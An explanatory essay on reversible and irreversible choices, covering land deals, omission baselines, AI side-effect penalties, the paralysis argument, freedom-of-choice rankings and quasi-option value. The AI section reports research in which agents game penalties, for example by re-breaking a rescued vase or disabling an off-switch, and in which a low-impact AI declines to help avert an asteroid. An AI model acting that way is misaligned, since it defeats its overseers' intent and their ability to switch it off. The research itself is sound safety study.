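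The comparison may be unfair because the company and the village want different things back. So suppose that both want only to restore the marsh. The work costs $150,000 whoever pays, so it gets the same score on Schubert and Garfinkel's formula in both cases. But it would take less than 1% of the company's money if the company paid, and fifteen years of the village's savings if the village did.

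A government grant of $250,000 could change the answer for the village, if the rancher was willing to sell. Pols and Romijn think the most important threshold for a community is the point where it can no longer reverse a change by itself, even if a government or international organisation still could. After that, the community depends on others deciding to help.

### Being able to go back and being willing to

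The company could have paid to restore the marsh before selling the land, but it had no financial reason to. Ibo van de Poel, who supervised Bergen's thesis, holds that anyone who tries out a new technology on society should be both able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. In Tanzania, the state could presumably have changed the law to let villages recover their land. Pols and Romijn explain such cases with an idea from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, that the people with the most power to change an unjust system often gain from keeping it.

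People may also fail to reverse a decision when nobody stops them. *Having second thoughts*, a work on the psychology of reversible decisions, notes that we tend to prefer decisions we can take back. For example, we pay full price for something we can return when we could buy it for less in a sale that allows no returns. Yet people often stick with their first choice. They may have chosen well, but *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) reports that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions than with irreversible ones, and regret them more. These findings concern individual choices and may not apply to governments or companies, but they are a reason not to assume that people who regret a decision will reverse it if they can.

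The chance that someone will undo an act is the chance that they can, multiplied by the chance that they will choose to if they can. If there is a 90% chance that the company could restore the marsh but only a 30% chance that it would then choose to, the village has a 27% chance of getting its marsh back. The two figures should be kept apart, because otherwise a company that does not want to pay for repairs can describe the damage as irreversible, and one that could pay but probably won't can describe it as reversible.

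A good contract can improve both figures. Pols and Romijn suggest that governments make companies draw up an exit strategy, pay a deposit into a fund before work begins, and agree in advance what compensation people will get if the business fails. They would also prefer villagers to keep their land rights and co-own the plantation, so that villagers would not have to win the land back after a bankruptcy. Tanzania shortened its leases in 2012, but only to 33 years, still much longer than either company lasted.

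## Is doing nothing a reversible choice?

Doing nothing can be harder to reverse than acting. Suppose a tenant has 28 days to appeal against an eviction. A tenant who appeals can withdraw the appeal the next day, but one who lets the 28 days pass loses the right to appeal and cannot get it back.

People easily overlook this kind of loss because they often judge what an act changed by asking what would have happened without it. By that measure, doing nothing never changes anything and so leaves nothing to undo. Whether an omission looks reversible therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with.

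### One house, three baselines

A family goes away for two weeks and hires a house-sitter to mend a leaking pipe above the kitchen. If nobody mends it, the ceiling will come down on the third day. A lodger is going to eat the cake in the fridge at the weekend. The family offers £100 for the repair but, to discourage meddling, will take off £5 a day for anything else in the house that isn't as it should be. The family has to define "as it should be".

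Doing nothing could mean keeping the house as the family left it. The sitter then loses money when the lodger eats the cake, and can prevent this by hiding it.

It could mean the house as it would have been if the sitter had never done anything. The cake then costs nothing, but the ceiling would have fallen, so keeping it up from the third day to the fourteenth would cost the sitter £60. The sitter therefore does best by mending the pipe, collecting the £100 and then knocking the ceiling down.

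The family could instead ask each morning how the house would turn out if the sitter did nothing from then on. By this test, the cake never counts as a change, and the saved ceiling counts only on the day of the repair. After that, the ceiling will stay up even if the sitter does nothing, so the sitter faces no further penalty and has no reason to wreck it.

| Baseline | Eaten cake | Saved ceiling |
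|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the house as the family left it | £5 every day | No charge |
| Inaction: the house if the sitter had never acted | No charge | £5 every day |
| Stepwise inaction: the house if the sitter does nothing from now on | No charge | £5 once |

These names come from research on AI, where designers have to define a baseline exactly before a program can use it.

### Penalties for side effects

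Some AI agents learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, which is calculated by a formula their designers write. The formula often leaves out things the designers care about. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its formula. The designers can correct the formula at once, but the equipment will still be broken.

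One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and r is the reward for the task. The baseline state is s′, d measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty, but the benefit of saving a second by walking through a vase will not.

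For d, designers could use the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under that policy. E is the expected value, and the maximum means the agent follows the best policy for reaching y. γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y.

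A penalty of 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ) has a serious fault. It reaches its maximum as soon as the baseline is out of reach, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which takes every state into account:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is how many there are, and the sum runs over every state s in S. The result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. In a world of ten states, all reachable from the baseline, with γ equal to 1, an action that puts three states out of reach scores 0.3, and an action that puts one out of reach scores 0.1. The agent gets no credit for states that become easier to reach, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero.

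### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares on a grid. They trained each agent for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs. They gave the best behaviour a score of 1 and the behaviour they wanted to avoid a score of 0.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, so adding the penalty made it behave worse. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with uneaten sushi, and the penalty counts that loss against the agent even though the person caused it.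 Both inaction baselines solved the problem because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

In another gridworld, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the points and put it back on the belt to break. This baseline compares the current world with one in which the agent had never acted, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. With the stepwise baseline, the agent was penalized once, when it moved the vase, and then left it off the belt.

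One version avoided this problem even with the inaction baseline by setting γ to 1 and counting only losses of reachability. An intact vase can still be broken later, so rescuing it makes no state unreachable and the agent receives no penalty.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by projecting two futures, one from the state after the action and one from the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In both, the agent does nothing from then on.

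### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner and colleagues measure change by what an agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its main task. If it spills paint in a factory, it makes every goal that involves a clean floor harder to achieve. The penalty for taking action a in state s is:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

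Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for extra goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then:

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the main task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Scale(s), the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of reward. The extra goals don't have to include what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that as few as five were enough.

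The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling its off switch would increase its abilities compared with doing nothing. If only losses counted, the agent would receive no penalty for disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues compared several agent designs on five tasks. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase without then putting it back where it would break.

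| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
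| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The failures on the vase and pallet tasks depend on the baseline, as in the house-sitter's case. The off-switch results are less consistent. When Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of that test, agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the table is stronger evidence about baselines than about which of the two measures is better.

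With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, because the formula compares doing nothing with itself. The penalty therefore can't show whether doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they found it hard to define a similar baseline for every task.

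### Effects that keep spreading

Gridworlds are small enough for a computer to list every state. In the real world, effects keep spreading, and a penalty that counted all of them would be enormous for every act. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) addressed this problem in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted to prevent a powerful AI from causing a disaster in pursuit of a simple goal such as making paperclips. Their formula is U = u − μR, where u is the task score, which has an upper limit, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight.

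Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The atoms of the world will lie in different places depending on whether the signal gets through. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. If X means that the AI is on, and V is a list of values for these measurements, then:

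R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

The penalty is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any such list. The council that counted cars also described the world coarsely, but for a different reason. Armstrong and Levinstein want a very long list because an AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of the measurements.

Using probabilities also deals with accidents that nobody could foresee. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter changes sides, and a very close election goes the other way. They do not count this as high impact, because any number of small things could have swung such an election.

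They also suggest measuring impact by how much evidence someone would later need to tell whether the AI had ever been on. This test leaves out a great deal. It would assign very little impact to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace, even though that person may have changed who was born in every later generation.

A weakness of low-impact AI is that it can allow a disaster by doing nothing. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask the AI to aim a laser at it, the AI will not help, because saving the Earth would make a huge difference compared with a world without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the two coordinates on the assumption that the other AI is off. One coordinate is not enough to hit the asteroid, so each AI's impact is low under that assumption. This stops working if the AIs can detect that they are both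 on.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still described a formal definition of low impact as "elusive". More recent work puts less weight on finding a perfect definition. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions, and adjusts λ while the agent is running instead of fixing it in advance. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that set a threshold from past errors, to limit how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run. This guarantee is useful for mistakes that people can repair, but less reassuring for irreparable ones, since even a low rate allows one to happen.

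### The argument for keeping still

In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal when doing so would end the round, because the penalty was larger than the reward. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that ordinary moral rules against doing harm would leave people similarly stuck. They think this is absurd and use it to argue against the rules.

1. Almost any act, such as driving to a shop, is likely to change which people come to exist, and so to cause many deaths and prevent many others.
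2. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm.
3. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.
4. The reasons for doing good are no stronger than the reasons for letting the same good happen.
5. People have no more reason to expect unforeseeable harms, or unforeseeable benefits, if they go out than if they stay in.
6. In the long run, unforeseeable effects matter far more than foreseeable ones.
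7. So people should do as little as possible, because then they will merely allow most of the harm that follows.

The deaths in step 1 come from ordinary risks such as driving. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. A driver who exists because of someone's trip to the shop therefore has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident, and the number of such people grows with each generation.

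Step 3 rests on the case of a driver who can save five people from the tide only by running over someone on the path. Most people think this would be wrong, even though the driver would be actively saving five lives. Without step 4, the good that people do might also get extra weight, which would cancel out the extra weight on harm. But if you could use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let the other person have it.

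MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday life to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. If rolling the dice is wrong, they see no reason why driving to the shop would be all right.

### Replies to the argument

Lenman holds that people can ignore effects they couldn't have foreseen. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that if this means ignoring any effect below a fixed probability, it would let someone press a button whose chance of killing a million people is just below the limit. Harm isn't excused by passing through other people's choices either, since selling weapons to a brutal dictator is wrong even if the dictator would otherwise buy them elsewhere. A long, obscure chain of causes is also no excuse. If you know that pressing the button on a magician's box will kill someone in the front row, you kill that person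 by pressing it, even if the box contains millions of hidden mechanisms.

*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defends a different reply, that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Driving to the shop, for example, is as likely to save any particular stranger as to kill them. MacAskill and Mogensen answer this kind of reply with the example of a town that buys an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save more people on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, yet buying it still seems wrong. But the town knows exactly how its ambulance will kill people, and nobody knows this about a trip to the shop, so the reply seems more convincing for the trip.

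The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the rule should cover only harm that people intend or use as a means. This would exempt shoppers, who don't intend anyone's death, but it would also exempt the driver on the way to the beach, who doesn't intend the pedestrian's death.

Another objection is that step 3 may be true but too weak to support the conclusion. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* compares everyday acts with having a child, which also leads to countless harms and benefits that the parents can't foresee. Most people who accept special rules against harm think that having children is permissible. If they are right, the good that results from a life must often be enough to justify the harm, and the same would apply to everyday acts such as a trip to the shop.

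Keeping still may also do harm rather than only allow it. If an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest and you stay there until they suffocate, you have killed them. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held that you make an outcome happen when it depends on your keeping still, because keeping still rules out nearly every other way you could have moved. On that view, a future that would have been different if you had gone out is partly your doing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that you could make a whole future happen without making any single event in it happen, but they say they are not fully confident that their argument requires people to keep still. If it doesn't, they think it probably requires something almost as unpleasant, such as giving in to every impulse and never making plans.

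Proponents of the paralysis argument suggest that people can escape it by devoting their lives to improving the long-run future, since the possible good is then as large as the possible harm. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that the same reasoning would forbid this too, because making a long human future more likely also leads to more of the harms that started the problem.

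### What makes one option the default?

People who reject any moral difference between doing and allowing can still favour inaction. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, examines people who are cautious about the difference they make. They choose a default option D, usually doing nothing, and judge any other option A by the expected value of u(A − D). A − D is how much better or worse A turns out than D, and the function u gives losses more weight than equal gains.

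Suppose there is a 50% chance that a tornado will happen only if you do nothing, and a 50% chance that it will happen only if you act. A tornado is worth 0 and no tornado is worth 1.

| | State 1 (50%) | State 2 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Difference made by acting | +1 | −1 |

If losses count double, acting scores ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, while doing nothing, as the default, scores zero. If acting were the default, it would score zero and doing nothing would score −½. Whichever option people call the default scores higher, even though the risk of a tornado is the same in both cases.

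St Jules objects that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to give one option this advantage. The choice of default can also be arbitrary. Someone with a monthly donation to a charity has to act to stop it, while someone without one has to act to start, so two people with the same money and the same evidence could follow the same rule and do opposite things. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *On the desire to make a difference* that wanting to make a difference can conflict with wanting the world to be better.

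One of St Jules's remedies is to line up each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. This matches a tornado under one option with a tornado under another, so the difference disappears. Another remedy is to treat each option as the default in turn and add up the results, but then the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available, which many people find hard to accept.

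These remedies don't help people who think doing harm really is worse than allowing it, since they have a moral reason to treat inaction differently. That reason concerns responsibility, though, and doesn't make a loss any easier to recover. A tenant who lets the deadline pass may have done nothing wrong, but still has no right to appeal on the 29th day.

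## How can we tell which choice leaves more options open?

A tenant facing eviction can appeal or let the deadline pass. If withdrawing an appeal would put the tenant in the same position as never having appealed, then appealing leaves more options open, because the tenant keeps every option they would have after missing the deadline and can also have a hearing.

We can rank choices by set inclusion. Let A be the set of outcomes a person can still reach after one choice, and B the set they can still reach after another. If everything in B is also in A (B ⊆ A), the first choice leaves at least as much open as the second. By this method, leaving the tailor's cloth white ranks higher because it keeps both colours available. The ranking doesn't require deciding whether an outcome, such as a hearing, is good.

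Most real choices are not nested like this. Suppose a school-leaver can afford one course. A nursing course could lead to work as a nurse, a midwife or a care-home manager, and a plumbing course could lead to work as a plumber or a heating engineer. Neither set of jobs contains the other, so set inclusion does not rank the two courses. Even the tailor's two choices stop being nested if the customer needs a black garment this evening.

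The more outcomes we list, the less likely it is that one choice leaves open every outcome the other does. Suppose there are n possible careers, and each of two choices has an independent, even chance of leaving each career open. The probability that one choice leaves open every career the other does is 2(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 11% for ten careers and about 0.6% for twenty.

Whole economies are hard to rank for a similar reason. Krishna and Thursby (1994), in *Flexibility*, point out that an economy can adapt well to one kind of shock and badly to another. In one standard model of trade, an economy cannot adjust at all when prices change but adjusts perfectly when its supply of labour or capital changes. They could, however, compare an economy with a more restricted version of itself. If a small country stops capital from crossing its borders, it becomes less flexible in response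 to any small enough shock. They also warn against judging flexibility by how much an economy has changed, since one that has changed little may just have had fewer shocks.

### Counting the options

The school-leaver could count the careers, which would favour nursing by three to two. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank finite sets this way, even though counting seems crude. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) sets out the axioms and the proof. A ⪰ B means that A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

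1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom. For all x and y, {x} ~ {y}.
2. Simple expansion monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. For all different x and y, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Strong independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. For any x in neither A nor B, A ⪰ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ⪰ B ∪ {x}.

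If the ranking is also transitive, so that A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C together imply A ⪰ C, the result is:

A ⪰ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

Here |A| is the number of options in A. The proof first shows that sets of equal size tie. Sets of one option tie by the first axiom. Adding b to both sides of {a} ~ {c} gives {a, b} ~ {c, b}, and adding c to both sides of {b} ~ {d} gives {b, c} ~ {d, c}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. For larger sets that share an option, we can remove it, use the result for the smaller sets, and add it back. If the sets share nothing, we can compare each of them with a third set of the same size that shares an option with both.

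We still need to show that a larger set ranks above a smaller one. If we pick as many options from the larger set as the smaller set has, the picked options tie with the smaller set. We then add back the remaining options one at a time. By the second and third axioms, each addition increases freedom, so the full set ranks higher.

Pattanaik and Xu thought the result showed that something was wrong with the axioms, and they did not recommend counting options. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen blamed the first axiom. Barberà and colleagues quote his example of someone who wants to walk home from the office. In one case the person may only walk, and in the other they may only hop on one leg. Each case offers one option, so the axiom treats them as equal. Sen thought this was absurd because the person would much rather walk.

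Pattanaik and Xu blamed the third axiom because it ignores how similar the options are. *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity* (Peragine and Romero-Medina, 2001) gives the example of a blue bus, a red bus and a red train. By the first axiom, having only the blue bus ties with having only the train. If the red bus is added to both, they still tie by the third axiom. But someone who can take either of two buses has hardly any choice compared with someone who can take a bus or a train.

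Near-duplicates also make it easy to manipulate a count. The plumbing college could list domestic, hospital and ship plumbing as separate careers, and its course would then appear to lead to more careers than the nursing course.

### Weighting for variety and value

One remedy is to count groups of similar options instead of single options. The blue bus and the red bus then form one group and the train another. But someone has to decide how similar options must be to share a group. Suppose trains leave at 8:00, 8:10 and 8:20. If trains in a group must leave within ten minutes of each other, there are two groups, because the first and last trains are too far apart to share one. If the limit is twenty minutes, there is one group. A commuter with a strict employer and a tourist could reasonably choose different limits.

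Peragine and Romero-Medina describe two ways to combine similarity with preferences, which can give different answers. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to either bus, and the blue bus to the red one. If we keep only the traveller's favourite and then count groups of similar options, we get one, the train. If we first group the two buses together and then keep the favourite from each group, we get two, the train and the blue bus.

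Sen thought that a person's own preferences should decide which options matter. Jones and Sugden, whose work Barberà and colleagues discuss, proposed using the preferences a reasonable person might have in that person's position. An option is significant if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise makes no difference.

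These two principles conflict with the axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a good apple to a rotten one. Adding the good apple to the rotten one increases freedom, so {good, rotten} ≻ {rotten}. Adding the rotten apple to the good one makes no difference, so {good, rotten} ~ {good}. But if {good} ~ {rotten}, the pair cannot offer more freedom than the rotten apple alone and the same freedom as the good one alone. One of these assumptions must be dropped, and which one depends on why freedom matters. If it matters because making difficult choices develops a person's character, adding an obviously better option might even reduce freedom, since the choice becomes easy.

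A rule can also score a set of options on both quality and quantity. Barberà and colleagues describe one by Dutta and Sen that gives a set A the score λ₁q + λ₂|A|, where |A| is the number of options in A and q is the number of options in the whole world that are no better than the best one in A. Suppose a person ranks eight possible jobs. One course leads only to their favourite, so q is 8. Another leads to four jobs, the best of which is their third choice, so q is 6. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the second course scores higher, by 10 to 9. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is still 1, the first scores higher, by 17 to 16. The axioms behind the rule do not determine how many points a better job is worth.

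### Not knowing what you will want

People may value extra options because they don't know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who chooses a set of options today and one option from it tomorrow. If this person has several possible future tastes, s, each with probability p(s), the value of a set is:

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) · max over x in A of u(x, s)

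Here u(x, s) is how good option x would be for someone with taste s. For each possible taste, the formula takes the value of the best option in the set, then averages these values. Suppose a family planning a holiday is equally likely to want sun or exercise.

| | Wants sun | Wants exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 0 |
| Mountains | 2 | 10 |
| City | 7 | 7 |

If the family must book one place now, the city is best, with an average of 7 against 5 for the beach and 6 for the mountains. If it can keep two places open, it should keep the beach and the mountains, which are worth 10 together. The city adds nothing to that pair, because the family would never choose it. The value of an option therefore depends on which others are available. The formula also gives a second bus no added value for someone who will never care about its colour.

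Kreps also proved the converse. If someone never ranks a set below one of its subsets, and if options that make no difference to them when added to a set still make no difference after the set has grown, then they rank sets exactly as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and used this formula. But more than one list of tastes may fit the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained a unique list by letting people choose among a richer collection of sets.

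Later economists, including Nehring (1999), treated a preference for flexibility as a way to allow for events that people can't foresee. This reading appeals to people worried about the distant future, but they still need numbers for u and p to use the formula. Chávez and Shachter (2013) argue in *Decision Flexibility* that people can build flexibility only against uncertainties they have spelled out. Someone planning to take passengers across a river might prepare for a broken oar and a thunderstorm but not for a leak in the boat.

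Chávez and Shachter measure how "brittle" a choice is by how far it falls short, on average, of the best choice for each outcome. They prove that the least brittle choice is always the one with the highest expected utility, so the measure adds nothing to ordinary decision theory. They then propose averaging the shortfall over everything a person might learn about the odds. Suppose a party outdoors is worth 100 in sunshine and 0 in rain, while a party on the porch is worth 70 and 50. With an 80% chance of sun, outdoors has the higher expected value, by 80 to 66. But if the forecast might change to any probability from 0 to 1, all equally likely, outdoors falls short of the best choice by about 16 on average and the porch by about 6, so the porch is more flexible even though outdoors is better on the present forecast. Both calculations depend on how much the host values each kind of party.

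### What people can reach, and at what cost

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, order positions by which other positions people can reach from them at a given cost. They had in mind decisions such as holding assets that are easy to sell, or delaying an investment that is hard to undo. Suppose one person has £200,000 in cash and another owns a house worth the same. Buying a house costs £3,000 in fees, selling one costs £8,000, and buying shares costs £50.

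| Limit on fees | Reachable from cash | Reachable from the house |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | Cash, shares | House |
| £5,000 | Cash, shares, house | House |
| £10,000 | Cash, shares, house | Cash, shares, house |

If fees are limited to £5,000, cash leaves more options open than the house, because everything reachable from the house is also reachable from cash. With a limit of £10,000 the two tie, and with £1,000 they can't be ranked this way, because each leads to something the other doesn't. Comparing them this way doesn't require deciding whether a house is better than shares, but someone still has to set the fee limit.

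Jones and Ostroy relate the value of a flexible position to how much information people expect to receive. Economic analysis of how much to pay for flexibility depends on this relationship, and so does the irreversibility effect.

### When an extra option makes things worse

All these rankings assume that an extra option does no harm. Suppose a town adds a valve that could empty its reservoir in an hour. The town can still do everything it could do before, so by set inclusion it has at least as many options. But if a full reservoir is worth 100, an empty one is worth −10,000, and there is a 1% chance that someone will open the valve by mistake, then adding the valve lowers the expected value from 100 to 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1.

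Whether an extra option helps depends on whether a person or chance makes the final choice, a distinction Barberà and colleagues draw. Suppose x is better than y. If the person will choose well, having both is at least as good as having x alone, but if chance might pick y, having x alone is better.

People can also be unreliable at choosing for themselves. A smoker who is trying to quit may prefer a house with no cigarettes in it. Dekel and colleagues extend Kreps's model to cover people who prefer fewer options in some circumstances and more in others.

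Options are also hard to compare when they depend on other people's choices. Two traders may each be able to rent the last market stall, but they can't both rent it, so adding up their separate options overstates what is open to them together. Giving one person more options may also leave another with fewer. If a landlord gains the right to evict at a week's notice, the tenant loses the option of staying.

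### How much survives without value judgements

Set inclusion ranks few choices, and the other measures rank more by using views about what is worth having. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, connects the two approaches by considering a range of preferences that a person might turn out to have. One set of options offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every preference in the range, its best option is at least as good as the other's.

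If the range contains only one preference, the ranking depends entirely on the best option in each set. If it contains every possible preference, sets can be ranked only by inclusion, because when B contains something that A lacks, somebody could want that thing most, and A would be worse for them. Between these extremes, leaving out more preferences lets people rank more choices. For the family planning a holiday, keeping the beach and the mountains is better than keeping only the city whether they want sun or exercise, even though neither set contains the other, but this no longer holds if they might turn out to want museums.

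Attainable utility preservation, a penalty for AI agents, can use randomly drawn goals, but its results may still depend on how designers draw them.

People can apply part of the reversibility rule without agreeing on which options are good. If they agree on how to describe the options, who will be choosing and how much that person can spend, they can say that one choice leaves at least as much open as another when it keeps every option the other keeps. Even then, they have reason to prefer the larger set of options only if they trust whoever will choose from it.

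How we describe the options can bring value judgements back in. A council that leaves an ancient yew standing can still fell it next year and widen the road then. Leaving the tree keeps every option open only if the council counts a road widened next year as the same outcome as a road widened now. People who are stuck in traffic every morning may not agree, because they would go without the wider road for a year.

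## When is it worth paying to keep a choice reversible?

Delaying the decision about the yew is worth another year of traffic only if the council might learn something that changes its mind. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found that preserving wild land has extra value if planners may later learn how much the land is worth.

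Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while considering a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often treat an uncertain benefit as if it were certain to equal its average. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

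### A fish farm in the bay

Suppose a county can license a fish farm in its bay. The first season would be worth £10 million. After that, the farm would bring in another £40 million if the tides carry its waste away, or cause a loss of £50 million if the waste settles and kills the oyster beds. The two outcomes are equally likely. Before the second season, a survey will show which one to expect, whether or not the farm has been built.

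If the county builds now and can't remove the farm, the expected value in millions is:

10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 50 = 5

If it waits, it misses the first season but builds only if the survey is favourable:

½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20

A county that looked only at the averages would build now, because building gains £5 million on average, but it would do £15 million better by waiting.

Now suppose the county can tow the farm away for £c million before the waste does any harm. Building now is then worth:

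10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × c = 30 − c/2

This holds as long as the removal cost, c, is at most 50. If removal cost more, the county would leave the farm in place and accept the loss.

| Choice | Expected value (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Build now, with no way to remove the farm | 5 |
| Wait for the survey | 20 |
| Build now, removal costs 10 | 25 |
| Build now, removal costs 20 | 20 |
| Build now, removal costs 40 | 10 |

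Waiting is best only if removal costs more than £20 million. If it costs less, the county should build now and be ready to remove what it built.

How much the county should pay for reversibility depends on its alternatives. Suppose the developer offers floating pens, which cost £10 million to remove, instead of fixed ones that have to stay. If the county must decide today, the floating pens are worth up to £20 million extra, because its choice is worth £25 million with them and £5 million without them. If it can wait for the survey, they are worth only up to £5 million extra, because waiting is worth £20 million without them.

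The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let F be the gain from the first season, L the later loss if things go badly, and b the probability that they do. Waiting is better than building irreversibly when:

b × L > F

The £40 million does not appear in this condition. If it were £400 million, building now and waiting would each be worth £180 million more, and waiting would still be ahead by £15 million. The county can still collect the later gains after waiting, so their size is no reason to build now. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in his 1983 work on business investment.

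### What waiting has to deliver

Without the survey, the county would face the same gamble next year but would have missed the first season. Building then would have an expected value of −£5 million, so the county would not build. Waiting would therefore be worth nothing, and building now would be better even if the county could never remove the farm.

The survey might also be wrong. If it gives the right answer with probability a, the farm's expected value after a favourable report is 40a − 50(1 − a) million pounds. The county gets a favourable report half the time, so waiting is worth 45a − 25 million pounds, as long as the survey is good enough to act on. This is more than £5 million only if a is above two thirds.

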